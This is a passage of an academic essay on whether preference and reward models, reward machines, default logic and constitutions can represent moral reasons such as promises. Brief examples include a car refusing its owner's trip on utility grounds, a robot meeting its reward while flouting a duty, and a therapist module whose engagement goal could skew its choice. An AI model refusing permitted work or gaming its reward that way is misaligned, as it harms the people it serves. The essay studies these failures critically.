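Here π(x, y) is her material payoff, and π(x, x) is what she would get if the other person did *x* too. The number κ, between 0 and 1, is her degree of morality. When κ is 0 she is purely self-interested, and when it is 1 she chooses whatever would be best for her if both did it.

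Suppose Maya and Tom have each promised to help the other move, and that their payoffs are those of the earlier prisoner's dilemma: 3 each if both keep their promises, 1 each if both break them, and 5 for breaking a promise while the other person keeps his, who gets nothing. Maya's utilities are then:

| | Tom keeps his promise | Tom breaks his promise |
|---|---|---|
| Maya keeps hers | 3(1 − κ) + 3κ = 3 | 0(1 − κ) + 3κ = 3κ |
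| Maya breaks hers | 5(1 − κ) + 1κ = 5 − 4κ | 1(1 − κ) + 1κ = 1 |

She keeps her promise to a reliable Tom only if κ is above 1/2, but she keeps it to an unreliable Tom if κ is above 1/3. With κ at 0.4, she lets him down if he keeps his word (3.4 against 3) and helps him if he doesn't (1.2 against 1), because she gains more by exploiting a reliable friend. This pattern is the opposite of guilt aversion, and few people would consider it a good way to treat friends.

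Alger and Weibull were inspired by Kant, but *homo moralis* considers how much she would get, so her reasoning at κ = 1 is closer to Harsanyi's comparison of rules than to Kant's test of maxims.

The formula extends to larger groups. In *Moral Consumers and the Environment* (2026), a consumer evaluates her choice by imagining that each other consumer will switch to it with probability κ. Suppose Tom has eleven helpers, each absence makes every helper worse off by 1, and an absentee gains 2 by staying away. A self-interested helper stays away, for a net gain of 1. A helper with κ at 0.2 imagines that two of the other ten will copy her, so she turns up because staying away would lose her 3 and gain her only 2.

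*Doing the right thing (or not) in a lemons-like situation* (2024) notes that a Kantian concern has a similar effect on choices to the false belief that one's own action influences the other person's. The model can therefore fit a conscientious person who doesn't hold this belief as well as it fits someone who does.

Estimating κ is difficult for a related reason. Boris van Leeuwen and Alger gave the utility function extra terms for disliking having more or less than the other person, and looked for the values that made people's choices in experiments most probable. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) applies the same method to agents built on GPT-4o. But different motives can lead to the same choice. In the 2024 experiment, a participant is indifferent between the selfish option and the alternative when

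κ = (z − β) / (1 − z),

where β measures how much she dislikes being ahead, and *z* depends on the payoffs. At z = 0.5, someone with β = 0.5 and no Kantian concern is indifferent, and so is someone with β = 0.2 and κ = 0.6. Any estimate of κ therefore depends on what other motives the model allows for and on whether the experiment can separate them.

### Preferences over descriptions

Capraro and colleagues point out that if the payoff π is money, *homo moralis* can't explain why people tell the truth when it loses them money, or why the wording of the options affects what they choose. In one experiment, people turned down low offers more often when the choice was called "rejecting the proposer's offer" than when it was called "reducing the proposer's payoff". *Language-based game theory in the age of artificial intelligence* (2024) reports that researchers have since replicated such effects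 many times. In one study, many people who stood to receive money from a stranger picked the instructions most likely to make the stranger generous.

The review therefore favours assigning utilities to descriptions of what happens. The modeller chooses a language, meaning a set of sentences that may be true or false. A situation is a complete and consistent list of which sentences are true, and the modeller assigns each one a utility. For Maya, the sentences might be "Maya promised", "Maya helps" and "Tom expects Maya to let him down". A situation in which she promised and doesn't help can then have a low utility, regardless of the money involved.

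The approach also covers beliefs. In an example from the review, players in a prisoner's dilemma do not want to confirm low expectations, and lose 6 if they defect when the other player expected them to. If Maya had this preference and thought Tom expected her to let him down, the concert would be worth 10 − 6 = 4 and she would help. Low expectations made a guilt-averse Maya more likely to go to the concert, so the modeller has to find out which emotion she has.

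A language can also be deliberately coarse. Shoppers may put $59.98 and $59.99 in the same price range but $60 in a higher one. If Maya's language contains only "on time" and "late", arriving four minutes after the agreed time can count as on time, and so as keeping her promise in full, which is how most people treat promises.

Language-based preferences describe behaviour better than payoffs do, but they are a doubtful account of moral reasons. If Maya tells herself that she is "rescheduling" with Tom, that may change her utility but not her obligation. The model can represent how people talk themselves out of a duty, but it would need a rule for which descriptions are fair before it could represent those people as mistaken.

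### What a reward for the present state leaves out

The reward functions of learning systems raise a more basic problem, because most of them depend only on the present state and the act the system chooses. Such rewards are *Markovian*. Suppose Maya has a household robot that can promise to do jobs for people. On Saturday morning it can carry Tom's boxes or mow her lawn:

| | First history | Second history |
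|---|---|---|
| Thursday | The robot promises to help Tom. | The robot talks to Tom about football. |
| Saturday at nine | Charged, in the hall, Tom loading his van | Charged, in the hall, Tom loading his van |
| What it should do | Carry the boxes | Mow the lawn |

If the state records only what is true on Saturday, both histories lead to the same state, *s*. Let Q(s, boxes) and Q(s, lawn) be the total rewards the robot can expect from then on. The first history requires Q(s, boxes) > Q(s, lawn) and the second requires the reverse, so no pair of numbers satisfies both. An extra reward for making promises on Thursday wouldn't help, because Q counts only rewards from Saturday on.

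Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, studied this kind of limit in general. They imagine a designer who wants a learning agent to do some task and can specify it as a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, or a partial ranking of sequences of states and acts, where a policy assigns an act to each state. They proved that, for each kind of specification, there are tasks that no Markovian reward can express.

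One type of example needs only two states. Suppose the robot has promised to phone Maya's aunt once over the weekend, on either day, and the state records only whether it is Saturday or Sunday. Let *a* be the extra reward for phoning on Saturday and *b* the extra reward for phoning on Sunday.

- Phoning only on Saturday must beat phoning on both days, so a > a + b, which means that *b* is negative.
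- Phoning only on Sunday must beat not phoning at all, so *b* is positive.

So no reward function can favour exactly one call. Abel and colleagues also found an efficient procedure that constructs a suitable reward function for a given task and environment, or shows that none exists. They tested it on random tasks in small environments, typically with four states and three possible acts. Almost every setting included tasks that no reward function could express, and the share of such tasks grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random tasks aren't a sample of human duties, so this doesn't show how often real duties cause the problem. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of two environments even though no single function works in both.

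The reward hypothesis, due to the computer scientist Richard Sutton, is that all goals and purposes amount to maximizing the expected sum of a reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly which preferences a Markovian reward can represent. If preferences over whole histories satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, some reward always represents them, because we can reward each event by the amount it adds to the utility of the history so far. But that reward may depend on everything that has happened, so it need not be Markovian.

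For it to depend only on the latest event, the preferences must satisfy a fifth axiom. Adding the same event *t* to the beginning of two histories, A and B, may shrink the difference in utility between them, but may not reverse it:

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B)), with γ(t) between 0 and 1.

Let A be carrying the boxes and B mowing the lawn. With the earlier numbers, A is worth 6 and B is worth 10, or 2 if mowing breaks a promise. If *t* is the promise, the left side is 6 − 2 = 4. If *t* is the chat about football, it is 6 − 10 = −4. So u(A) − u(B) would have to be both positive and negative, which means preferences that respect promises violate the axiom. Bowling and colleagues proved that the five axioms are necessary and sufficient, and they provide a computer-checked version of the proof.

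Their theorem doesn't put promises beyond the reach of rewards, because a designer can give the system a state that includes the promise.

### Giving the system a memory

If the state includes a note that the robot has promised, the two Saturdays are different states and can have different rewards. But the designer must know what to note. Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, simulated a care robot that should give care only if the patient's latest signal was consent. The state recorded a signal when the patient gave it, but not afterwards. A standard program inferred a reward function from correct behaviour and then acted on it. In each of 500 trials, the program did the wrong thing between 30% and 70% of the time.

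Kasenberg and colleagues accept that adding the patient's latest signal to the state would work here. But they object that designers who know which parts of the past matter for a norm practically know the norm already, so they have little left to learn from behaviour. Designers could record the whole past instead, but then the system would never be in the same state twice and couldn't apply what it had learned.

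Reward machines are a compromise. Toro Icarte and Klassen (2020), in *Reward Machines*, describe them as simple machines with a finite number of states that change when certain events occur, and that determine the reward at each step. *Reward Learning using Structural Motifs in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the example of delivering mail: the machine changes state when the robot picks up the mail, and only then does delivery earn a reward. A machine for the promise to Tom could look like this:

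| Machine's state | Event | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing owed | The robot promises to help | 0 | Help owed |
| Help owed | The robot carries the boxes | 0 | Nothing owed |
| Help owed | Tom releases the robot | 0 | Nothing owed |
| Help owed | Saturday ends | −8 | Apology owed |

The robot acts on the machine's state and the state of the world, which together contain all the memory it needs. The table also captures part of what it means to owe something *to* Tom, because nobody else's permission changes the state. But a finite machine can't keep track of an unlimited number of promises, and even ten separate promises, each either outstanding or not, need 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states.

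Ordinary reward machines can't represent rewards that vary by chance, so *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) introduces a version that can. This would matter if breaking a promise sometimes cost a friendship and sometimes led only to a complaint. A system can also learn a reward machine from experience, but a machine that merely predicts rewards correctly may remember nothing useful. *Learning Reward Machines* (2021) therefore looks for machines that remember enough to predict what the system will observe next. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) separates tasks in which the rewards themselves train a system to update its memory from tasks in which they don't. Promises can easily be of the second kind, since the system earns no reward when it makes one.

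Temporal logic offers another way to write down such requirements. Its formulas combine ordinary statements with operators such as G ("at this and every later time") and F ("now or at some later time"). The promise might become

G(promise → F(boxes or release)),

meaning that whenever the robot makes the promise, it later carries the boxes or Tom releases it. As written, the robot could comply by turning up in ten years, so the formula also needs a deadline. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that reward machines and temporal logic can both express a pattern like the single phone call, which Markovian rewards can't. It also shows that temporal logic can't express some rankings that Markovian rewards can. A history either satisfies a formula or doesn't, so the formula alone doesn't rank arriving an hour late above not coming at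 all. Kasenberg and colleagues add degrees by counting how many moments we would have to delete from a history for the rest to comply.

### Keeping several rewards apart

Designers can also give a system several rewards without adding them together. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that, for any set of policies that assign one act to each state, some set of separate rewards can pick out those policies. For the phone call, one reward could add a point for each call, with a required total of at least 1, and another could subtract a point for each call, with a required total of at least −1. Only policies with exactly one call meet both conditions. But separate rewards can't replace memory in Tom's case, because no policy that assigns a single act to Saturday's state gives the right act for both histories.

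Systems that treat some rewards as limits also violate the axioms behind ordinary utility. Bowling and colleagues give an abstract example, and promises provide a simple one. Suppose the robot maximizes Maya's enjoyment but accepts at most a 10% chance of breaking a promise. Plan A is worth 5 with no such risk, and Plan B is worth 10 with a 20% risk, so the robot chooses A. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the robot carries out its chosen plan or does nothing, which is worth 0 and carries no risk. The coin toss reduces B's risk to 10%, which is allowed, and B's expected value of 5 beats A's 2.5, so the robot chooses B. The independence axiom forbids this reversal. A strict order that always puts promises before enjoyment violates the continuity axiom instead and, like lexical priority, lets even a tiny risk of breaking a promise outweigh any amount of enjoyment.

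### Learning what a group expects

A system that learns from people's behaviour also has to distinguish what they want from what they think they ought to do. In *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) doubt that inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, can do this. They imagine a shopper with 50 dollars who sees a trinket that costs 30 and is worth 60 to her. Buying it gains her 30. If the punishment for being caught stealing is 100, her expected gain from stealing is 60 − 100*p*, where *p* is the probability of being caught. Stealing therefore gains her more than buying whenever *p* is below 0.3, and a machine that learned from such shoppers would learn to steal.

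A machine that observed only good behaviour might still learn what to do without learning why. Arnold and colleagues note that when somebody is in pain, one person may call a nurse and another may hold the sufferer's hand, and both can be following the same norm. They also think a machine should be able to give its reasons and say what it would have done in other circumstances, which a reward function doesn't enable it to do.

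*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) addresses part of this problem by separating individual desires from shared norms. Each simulated agent has its own reward function and assumes that the others may also be following common rules. It treats their repeated actions against their own interests as evidence of a rule. A norm is a test of an agent's history, so it can require something because of what happened earlier. An obligation has a triggering condition, a required result and a deadline.

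Imagine that Maya has just moved to a town and doesn't know how seriously people take promises there. She gives a probability of 0.1 to a norm of keeping them even when something better comes up. She thinks people would turn down a tempting invitation to keep a promise with probability 0.9 if there were such a norm and 0.3 if there weren't. After she has seen one person do this, her probability rises to 0.25, after two it is 0.5, and after three 0.75. If a violation costs her 8, she subtracts 8 times this probability from the value of the concert:

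- With no observations, the concert is worth 10 − 0.8 = 9.2, so she goes.
- After two, it is worth 10 − 4 = 6, the same as helping Tom.
- After three, it is worth 10 − 6 = 4, so she helps.

In the main simulation, a newcomer watched three experienced agents gather apples, clean a river and pay the cleaner. It considered 68 possible norms, of which five were in force. After 300 steps it had learned an average of 83% of those five, while methods that learn by trial and error need millions of steps. But only 32% of the norms it was confident about were in force. For example, it concluded that agents mustn't move when the river was more than 55% polluted, because the others always kept the river cleaner than that.

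The newcomer also had trouble learning obligations that are hard to fulfil. The farmer had to run after the cleaner to pay him and often failed, so after 300 steps the newcomer gave this obligation an average probability of only 0.4. People usually understand that someone who tried to keep a promise and failed was still bound by it. In another simulation, new agents replaced older ones that died. A ban on eating too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but obligations disappeared even when they lived for 600. One likely reason is that agents reconsidered which norms to follow every ten steps, and so abandoned obligations before fulfilling them.

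Even when no agent knew any norms at the start, the group converged on some, many of which served no purpose. Like the machine among shoplifters, these agents learn what a group does, whether or not it is justified. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that future agents should also consider what norms are for and when it makes sense to follow them.

### Where the moral content comes from

Most of the models here take their moral content from outside the preference framework. Edelman and colleagues raise this objection against economists' corrections of preferences, and it also applies to preferences about preferences. Sen's meta-ranking needs a standard for which ranking is more moral. Krupka and Weber get their standard from a survey, and the designer of the reward machine had to know that only Tom can release the robot. Even Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's newcomer started with a list of possible norms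 and a penalty for violating them.

Some models are meant to derive moral content from payoffs. *Homo moralis* needs only π and κ. In later work, Kimbrough and Vostroknutov define the best outcome as the one with the least total regret, where a player's regret is the difference between what she could have had and what she gets. But according to Capraro and colleagues, this model can't explain why people are honest when a lie would leave everyone better off, and *homo moralis* also has difficulty explaining honesty if π is money. Each model also rests on a moral assumption about what matters, which is universal adoption in *homo moralis* and total regret in Kimbrough and Vostroknutov's model.

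A defender of these enlarged models can reply that a model can represent moral reasons without explaining where they come from. A ledger can record that Maya owes someone £50 without explaining why people should pay their debts. Abel and colleagues take a similar view of rewards. They distinguish the task Alice wants Bob to do from how she conveys it to him, and treat reward only as a way of conveying it.

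This reply seems right as an answer to the claim that preference models can't represent promises at all. But, like redescribing outcomes, it gives up the idea that preferences come first. The reward machine tracks whether the robot owes Tom help, but that may still not be the robot's reason for acting. The robot carries the boxes to avoid losing 8, and it would do the same if the machine tracked a parking fine. If Tom broke his leg on Friday and needed a lift to hospital more than help with his boxes, the robot would still lose 8 for leaving the boxes, unless its designer had thought of that case.

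## AI systems that represent moral reasons directly

A robot that carries Tom's boxes to avoid losing 8 points keeps a record of its promise to carry them, but the record only affects its score. In some researchers' systems, facts such as a promise or an injury are premises from which the system derives what it ought to do, while rewards or learned preferences determine how it does it.

### Default rules and priorities

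Several of these systems use a logic that the philosopher John Horty presented in *Reasons as Defaults* (2012). A default rule supports a conclusion unless a stronger consideration defeats it. Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, a paper that shares its title with Markovits's article, explain how the logic works. A theory consists of background facts, default rules and a priority order, which may leave some rules unranked. Maya's theory might be:

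- **Facts:** She promised to help Tom, the concert will be superb, and she can't do both.
- **Promise rule:** If she promised to help, help.
- **Concert rule:** If the concert will be superb, go.
- **Priority:** The promise rule ranks above the concert rule.

To find out what she ought to do, we look for a set of rules that she could coherently act on. We take a candidate set, add the conclusions of its rules to the facts, and check every rule in the theory. A rule is *binding* if it passes three tests:

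1. The facts and added conclusions imply its premise, so they trigger the rule.
2. They don't imply the opposite of its conclusion.
3. No triggered rule of higher priority has a conclusion that, given the facts, excludes its conclusion.

A candidate set is *proper* if it contains exactly the rules that turn out to be binding.

| Candidate set | Binding rules | Proper? |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | promise rule | no |
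| Promise rule | promise rule | yes |
| Concert rule | none | no |
| Both rules | none | no |

If we start from the concert rule, for example, the promise rule fails the second test because Maya can't both go to the concert and help Tom. The concert rule fails the third because the promise rule outranks it. Only the set containing just the promise rule is proper, so Maya ought to help Tom. If neither rule outranked the other, the set containing just the concert rule would also be proper, and Baum and colleagues would conclude only that she ought to either help Tom or go to the concert.

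The defeated rule stays in the theory, and its premise is still true. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* shows why this matters with the example of someone who can either keep a promise to meet a friend for dinner or save a drowning child. She ought to save the child, but the promise is still a reason, and it helps explain why she feels she should apologize to her friend afterwards. A ranking with "save the child" at the top doesn't show that the promise is still a reason.

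Tom's release of Maya from her promise removes a reason to help without giving her a reason not to. A rule "if Tom has released her, don't help", ranked above the promise rule, would misrepresent this, because she would then have to stay away from Tom's flat even if the concert were cancelled and he would be glad of the company. Philosophers call a fact like Tom's release an undercutting defeater, and Horty represents it with rules about other rules. Here the rule would be "if Tom has released her, disregard the promise rule". This rule mentions only Tom, so Maya's sister can't release her.

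The concert rule is now the only binding one, so the theory implies that Maya ought to go to the concert. This is too strong if "ought" means a moral duty, since Tom has only left her free to go. The remedy is to include only moral rules in the theory and use her preferences to choose among the acts those rules permit. Once Tom releases her, no moral rule is binding and she may do either. Such permissions are hard to represent with a ranking of outcomes.

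The logic doesn't supply the rules or their priorities, so someone who ranked the concert rule first could prove just as rigorously that Maya ought to break her promise.

### A learning agent with a moral filter

Baum and colleagues combine a theory of this kind with reinforcement learning. Their example is a simulated robot that delivers packages across a narrow bridge. People wander about and sometimes fall into the water, where they drown unless the robot pulls them out. If the robot enters a square of the bridge where someone is standing, it pushes that person off. It needs a rule to wait if someone is on the bridge and a rule to rescue anyone who is drowning. Baum and colleagues rank the rescue rule higher.

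At each step, the robot does the following:

1. It identifies the morally relevant facts, which the simulation supplies as labels.
2. For each duty they trigger, it lists the moves that could begin to fulfil the duty. If no move is on every list, it records that the duties conflict.
3. It finds the proper sets of rules and picks one at random if there are several.
4. It rules out every move that doesn't fit the duties in that set, and chooses among the rest by what it has learned from its delivery rewards.

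The robot can start with no moral rules. When it does something impermissible, a judge tells it what it should have done and why, for instance that it should have rescued a man because he was drowning. The robot adds this rule if it doesn't already have it, and ranks it above the rules it was acting on. Unlike a vote for one answer over another, the correction includes a reason, and it applies to every later situation with the same relevant facts.

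This can also make a single correction apply too widely. Suppose Maya's household robot leaves to help Tom while her sister is lying in the kitchen with a broken leg. A judge tells the robot that it should have stayed because her sister was hurt. If the new rule's premise is just "someone is hurt", the robot will also break its next promise when her sister stubs her toe. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* raises a similar objection to a system with a fixed order of values, since a consideration that matters more in one situation may matter less in another. A judge could avoid the mistake by saying "seriously hurt", but would have to foresee the problem. Baum and colleagues leave the problem of inconsistent judges for later work.

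### What the 2025 implementation found

Dargasz (2025) built and tested such a robot in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*. It had separate neural networks for delivering packages, rescuing people and predicting which moves would push someone off the bridge. A program with fixed rules served as the judge, and over 100 practice runs the robot learned both moral rules and their order. Dargasz compared it with a robot trained on a single reward that combined delivery and moral terms, weighted so that the best policy would always put morality first.

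| In 1,000 test runs | Reason-based robot | Combined-reward robot |
|---|---|---|
| Packages delivered | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Runs in which someone needed rescue | 631 | 874 |
| Rescues | 631 | 874 |
| People pushed off the bridge | 44 | 0 |

The reason-based robot followed its theory. The number of people it pushed matched the number of runs in which it detected a conflict between its duties, and in those runs it put the rescue first, as the judge had taught it.

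But the combined-reward robot behaved better. It had learned that it could wait for the bridge to clear and still reach the drowning person in time. It had also learned where people fell in, and went there in advance. The reason-based robot reacted only once someone was in the water. By then it had often finished its delivery, so fewer of its runs included a rescue.

Dargasz then made the outcomes uncertain and started every run with a conflict between the two duties. When a person in the water had a 10% chance of drowning at each step and a collision had a 50% chance of pushing someone in, the robot arrived in time in 761 of 1,000 runs and pushed someone into the water in 456. When the chance of drowning was 30%, it arrived in time in only 413 runs and pushed someone into the water in 450, but its priorities didn't change. Dargasz sees an advantage in this, since tiny changes in probability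 can't suddenly alter the robot's moral behaviour, but acknowledges that ignoring probabilities is a serious limitation. Moral rules for uncertain situations need premises about risk, such as "he will probably drown before the bridge clears".

The reason-based design was easier to adapt. When Dargasz moved the dangerous spot from the shore to a bridge, both robots at first failed to rescue most people. Retraining the rescue network fixed the reason-based robot, while the other robot needed new weights and complete retraining. Other changes were harder. When Dargasz moved the person blocking one bridge onto the other bridge, the reason-based robot pushed people in 438 of 1,000 runs without detecting a conflict, because its network no longer identified dangerous moves correctly. The robot then had to retrain two networks.

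The robot's rewards also determined how it interpreted its duties. The judge expected it to keep off an occupied bridge, but its reward penalized only pushing, so it walked onto the bridge and stopped before reaching the person. A robot with a perfect rule about promises could likewise carry Tom's boxes to a skip if its training rewarded it for emptying the flat.

In one sense, the robot acts for a reason. It goes to the water because someone is drowning, and without the rescue rule it would continue its delivery. This resembles what Arpaly requires for moral worth, that a person act for the reasons that make her act right. But *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* distinguishes explaining why an act is right from explaining why a fact counts in its favour. The robot's theory can explain that rescuing the man is right because he is drowning. It can't explain why his drowning matters,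 because that would require something like his welfare or dignity, which the theory doesn't contain. The robot has the rule only because the judge supplied it, and it would just as readily have learned to rescue only people in red coats.

### GRACE and the AI therapist

Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, extend this design to AI agents of almost any kind, including language models. They argue that most agents combine moral and practical considerations in a single decision procedure, which makes their decisions hard to understand, challenge or check. GRACE separates the work into three modules:

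- The **moral module** uses default rules to work out which types of action are permissible.
- The **decision-making module** contains the original agent, which chooses how to pursue its goals within those limits.
- The **guard** checks whether the chosen action really belongs to a permitted type, and blocks it if not.

A moral advisor outside the system corrects the rules. It could be a user, a committee of experts or a set of publicly agreed principles.

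Their example is an AI therapist, which they don't recommend building yet. It starts with two rules, to protect sensitive information and to follow the patient's explicit wishes, and the second has priority. If a patient asks it to send her notes to her doctor, her wish overrides the privacy rule.

A patient then writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. Only the privacy rule applies, so the system keeps his location private and does nothing else. The advisor objects that it should have reported the foreseeable harm. The moral module adds a rule to report such risks and ranks it above privacy.

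Next, the patient sends the same message but asks the system not to intervene. The rule about his wishes now conflicts with the rule about harm, and neither has priority. The moral module permits either reporting the risk or respecting his wish, so the decision-making module has to choose. Its choice may depend on how likely he is to hurt himself, whether an intervention would work and how each option would affect its own goals. If it decides to phone for help, the guard checks that it is calling an emergency number.

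The module that GRACE was designed to keep within moral limits therefore makes the hardest moral decision. If that module had learned to keep patients using the service, it might respect his wish for the wrong reason. The advisor could add a priority, but only after seeing the problem, perhaps after a patient had been harmed. Jahn and colleagues use the therapist to illustrate the design and leave a full evaluation for later.

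GRACE would suit Maya's digital assistant better, because a false excuse to Tom is easier to anticipate. A rule against deceiving friends could rank above the rule to follow Maya's wishes, and the guard could block a false excuse about a sick aunt. But the guard would have to detect that the excuse was false, which may require a neural network trained on examples. Learning would therefore still determine much of what counts as breaking the explicit rules.

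### Testing a plan's reasons

The systems described so far take their moral rules from a judge or an advisor. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, want at least some principles that don't depend on anyone's moral opinions. They argue that a description of how people behave doesn't by itself imply how anyone ought to behave. A machine that only imitates people will therefore copy their faults, as Microsoft's chatbot Tay did when it picked up racist language from Twitter users.

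Their main alternative is a version of Kant's universal-law test. They apply it to an *action plan*, which includes an act and the reasons a person takes to justify it. In their example, someone plans to steal a watch because he wants it and can get away with stealing it. For an agent *a*, let C₁(a) mean that *a* wants an item on display in a shop, C₂(a) that *a* can get away with stealing it, and A(a) that *a* steals it. The plan passes only if

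◇ₐ P( C₁(a) ∧ C₂(a) ∧ A(a) ∧ ∀x( C₁(x) ∧ C₂(x) ⇒ₓ A(x) ) ).

Here ⇒ₓ means that person *x* takes the reasons on the left to justify the act on the right, P means "it is physically possible that", and ◇ₐ means "*a* can rationally believe that". In words, the thief must be able to rationally believe that he could still carry out his plan, for the same reasons, if everyone with those reasons did the same. He can't rationally believe this, because shops would improve their security and he would no longer get away with it.

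The reasons in a plan have to be as general as the person's actual reasons. Otherwise a thief could add the serial number of the watch he steals to his reasons and pass the test, since nobody else would have the same reasons.

The test works well on Maya's excuse. Her assistant's plan would be to tell Tom that her aunt is ill, because she wants to get out of a promise and he will believe it. If everyone invented sick relatives for those reasons, Tom wouldn't believe the excuse, so the assistant can reject the plan without calculating how much Tom minds being deceived.

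The test is less helpful in identifying good reasons. Mia plans to help Tom because his sister is her boss, and she could still do so if everyone in her position did the same. Her plan passes, as does a plan to help him because of a promise. The test rules out some bad reasons but doesn't show why Maya's reason is better than Mia's.

Kim and colleagues add principles of respect for autonomy and utility maximization. They use preferences and opinions only as evidence of the facts needed to apply these principles. In some places, for example, drivers expect others to push into moving traffic without waiting for a gap. If a survey established this, a plan to merge this way would pass the universal-law test, because traffic already flows when everyone does it. A survey of preferences could also help estimate utility, but majority approval wouldn't make an act right.

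McDonald objected in 2022 that this is too hard for machines. A machine would have to judge what it is rational to believe, understand what people think justifies their acts, and imagine a world in which everyone followed the same plan. This objection is weaker now that language models are much better at such reasoning. But a fluent description of a plan's reasons may still be wrong about why the machine or person would act.

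McDonald's objections to the principles themselves don't depend on the state of technology. The autonomy principle requires a person's plans to be consistent with other people's. If two guests at a party both plan to eat the last piece of brie, whoever takes it first thwarts the other's plan but does nothing wrong. The utility principle might lead a self-driving car to refuse a trip to buy cheese because its owner could do more good elsewhere, much as Russell's robot abandons Harriet's dinner.

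McDonald also thinks a Kantian machine should give more weight to Kant's principle that we must never treat a person merely as a means. If Tom helps Maya move in return, she uses his van-loading skills, but she doesn't treat him *merely* as a means, because he has agreed. McDonald argues that recognizing this difference takes moral insight, which the formal tests don't provide.

### Principles drawn from people's justifications

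Developers of language models usually write principles in ordinary language instead of formal logic. They call a list of such principles a constitution and train the model to follow it. One method, Inverse Constitutional AI, collects people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers and uses a language model to propose principles that would explain the votes.

*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) shows how such guesses can go wrong. A user tells a chatbot, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" The chatbot politely asks what this means in both of its answers, and a rater prefers the longer one. She thought the other answer was dismissive because it included a request to rephrase the question in English. From her choice alone, we might wrongly infer that she likes detail.

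Their own method uses the justifications that raters wrote for their votes:

1. A language model rewrites each justification as one or more general principles.
2. A program groups principles with similar meanings.
3. The language model summarizes the most typical principles in each group.
4. The researchers keep the summaries that best predict the original votes.

Half of the final ten principles came from this process and half from a survey in which people described how AI should behave in general. The researchers included the survey because raters seldom mention problems that a well-behaved chatbot has already learned to avoid. For example, words related to fairness appeared in 11.5% of the survey answers but only 0.7% of the raters' justifications.

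Fifty-one people compared the resulting constitution with one based on votes alone. Forty-one preferred the new constitution for their own use, and 10 preferred the vote-based one. When asked which had the better moral grounding, 43 chose the new one and 2 chose the vote-based one. The researchers also trained a small language model on each constitution and gave both models 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. They judged that 11% of the answers from the model trained on the new constitution contained harmful or violent suggestions, compared with 37% from the other model.

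Justifications may not have caused these large differences. The constitution based on votes alone mostly concerns style, such as answering directly and using clear paragraphs. The new one also includes principles against bias and harmful information, which are common themes in the survey. All 70 comments that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness came from people who preferred the new constitution. The experiment shows that people want a constitution to cover more than style, but it doesn't separate the effect of the justifications from that of the survey. When another 50 people rated the principles one at a time, they showed no clear overall preference for either set.

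The method also discards part of what the raters wrote. The principle "Interact in a friendly, kind, and respectful manner" keeps the conclusion of a justification like the one about the flurk but omits the reason for it. The constitution does not rank its principles either. During training, the researchers applied one randomly chosen principle at a time and had another language model vote for the answer that fitted it better. They then trained the model on about 4,000 of these votes. The system still learned from preferences, although these were now a machine's judgements about a written principle.

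Moral Graph Elicitation, the interview method of Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, gives people more say over priorities because participants compare the values themselves. But developers still have to train a model to apply the results.

A constitution can also include the reasons for its principles. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, explains many of its principles, and the company decides which should take priority. Explanations could help in cases that a principle doesn't mention. An assistant that follows the bare principle "don't write false excuses" has no guidance on a message that lures Tom to a surprise party. If it is also told that false excuses are wrong because they deprive people of choices they would want to make, it has a reason to treat the party message differently.

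### Whether training in moral reasoning carries over

Two of the researchers behind the constitution study later tested whether models can learn to apply principles they haven't seen before. In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained five language models to write a draft answer, criticize it using a list of principles, and revise it if necessary. The models first imitated examples written mostly by a larger model, then trained by reinforcement learning, which rewarded revisions that fitted the principles better than the drafts. The researchers drew a new selection from 125 principles for each prompt so that the models couldn't memorize one list.

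In the main test, the researchers used principles they had kept out of training. A language model from a different company than the training judge's compared the answers. It preferred the trained models' answers to those of the original models, which had the same principles in their instructions, in 82.5% to 94.7% of comparisons. The trained models still won 66.8% to 86.9% of the time when the researchers told the original models to criticize and revise their answers, so the lack of an instruction to check their drafts doesn't fully explain the difference. In a smaller check, most human raters agreed with the general result.

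The skill also carried over to medical and financial questions, though less evenly. One model won 51.5% of financial comparisons against its original version, which is no clear improvement, while another won 82.4%.

The closest comparison with ordinary preference training was between the model trained to reason and one that had learned from an AI judge's votes to follow a fixed constitution. Both models had the new principles in their instructions. The model trained to reason won 77% of comparisons on new general principles, 72% on medical questions and 59% on financial ones.

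This is good evidence that practice in reasoning about principles helps models with new ones. It is weaker evidence that reasons teach a model more than comparisons do, because the two models differed in other ways. The reasoning model had practised with many combinations of principles and the other with a fixed set, so variety alone might explain some of the advantage. The reasoning model's rewards also came from comparisons between answers. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same choices, one with people's reasons and one without. It would then test both on cases where one reason applies without another, such as when someone has made Tom a promise but he no longer needs help.

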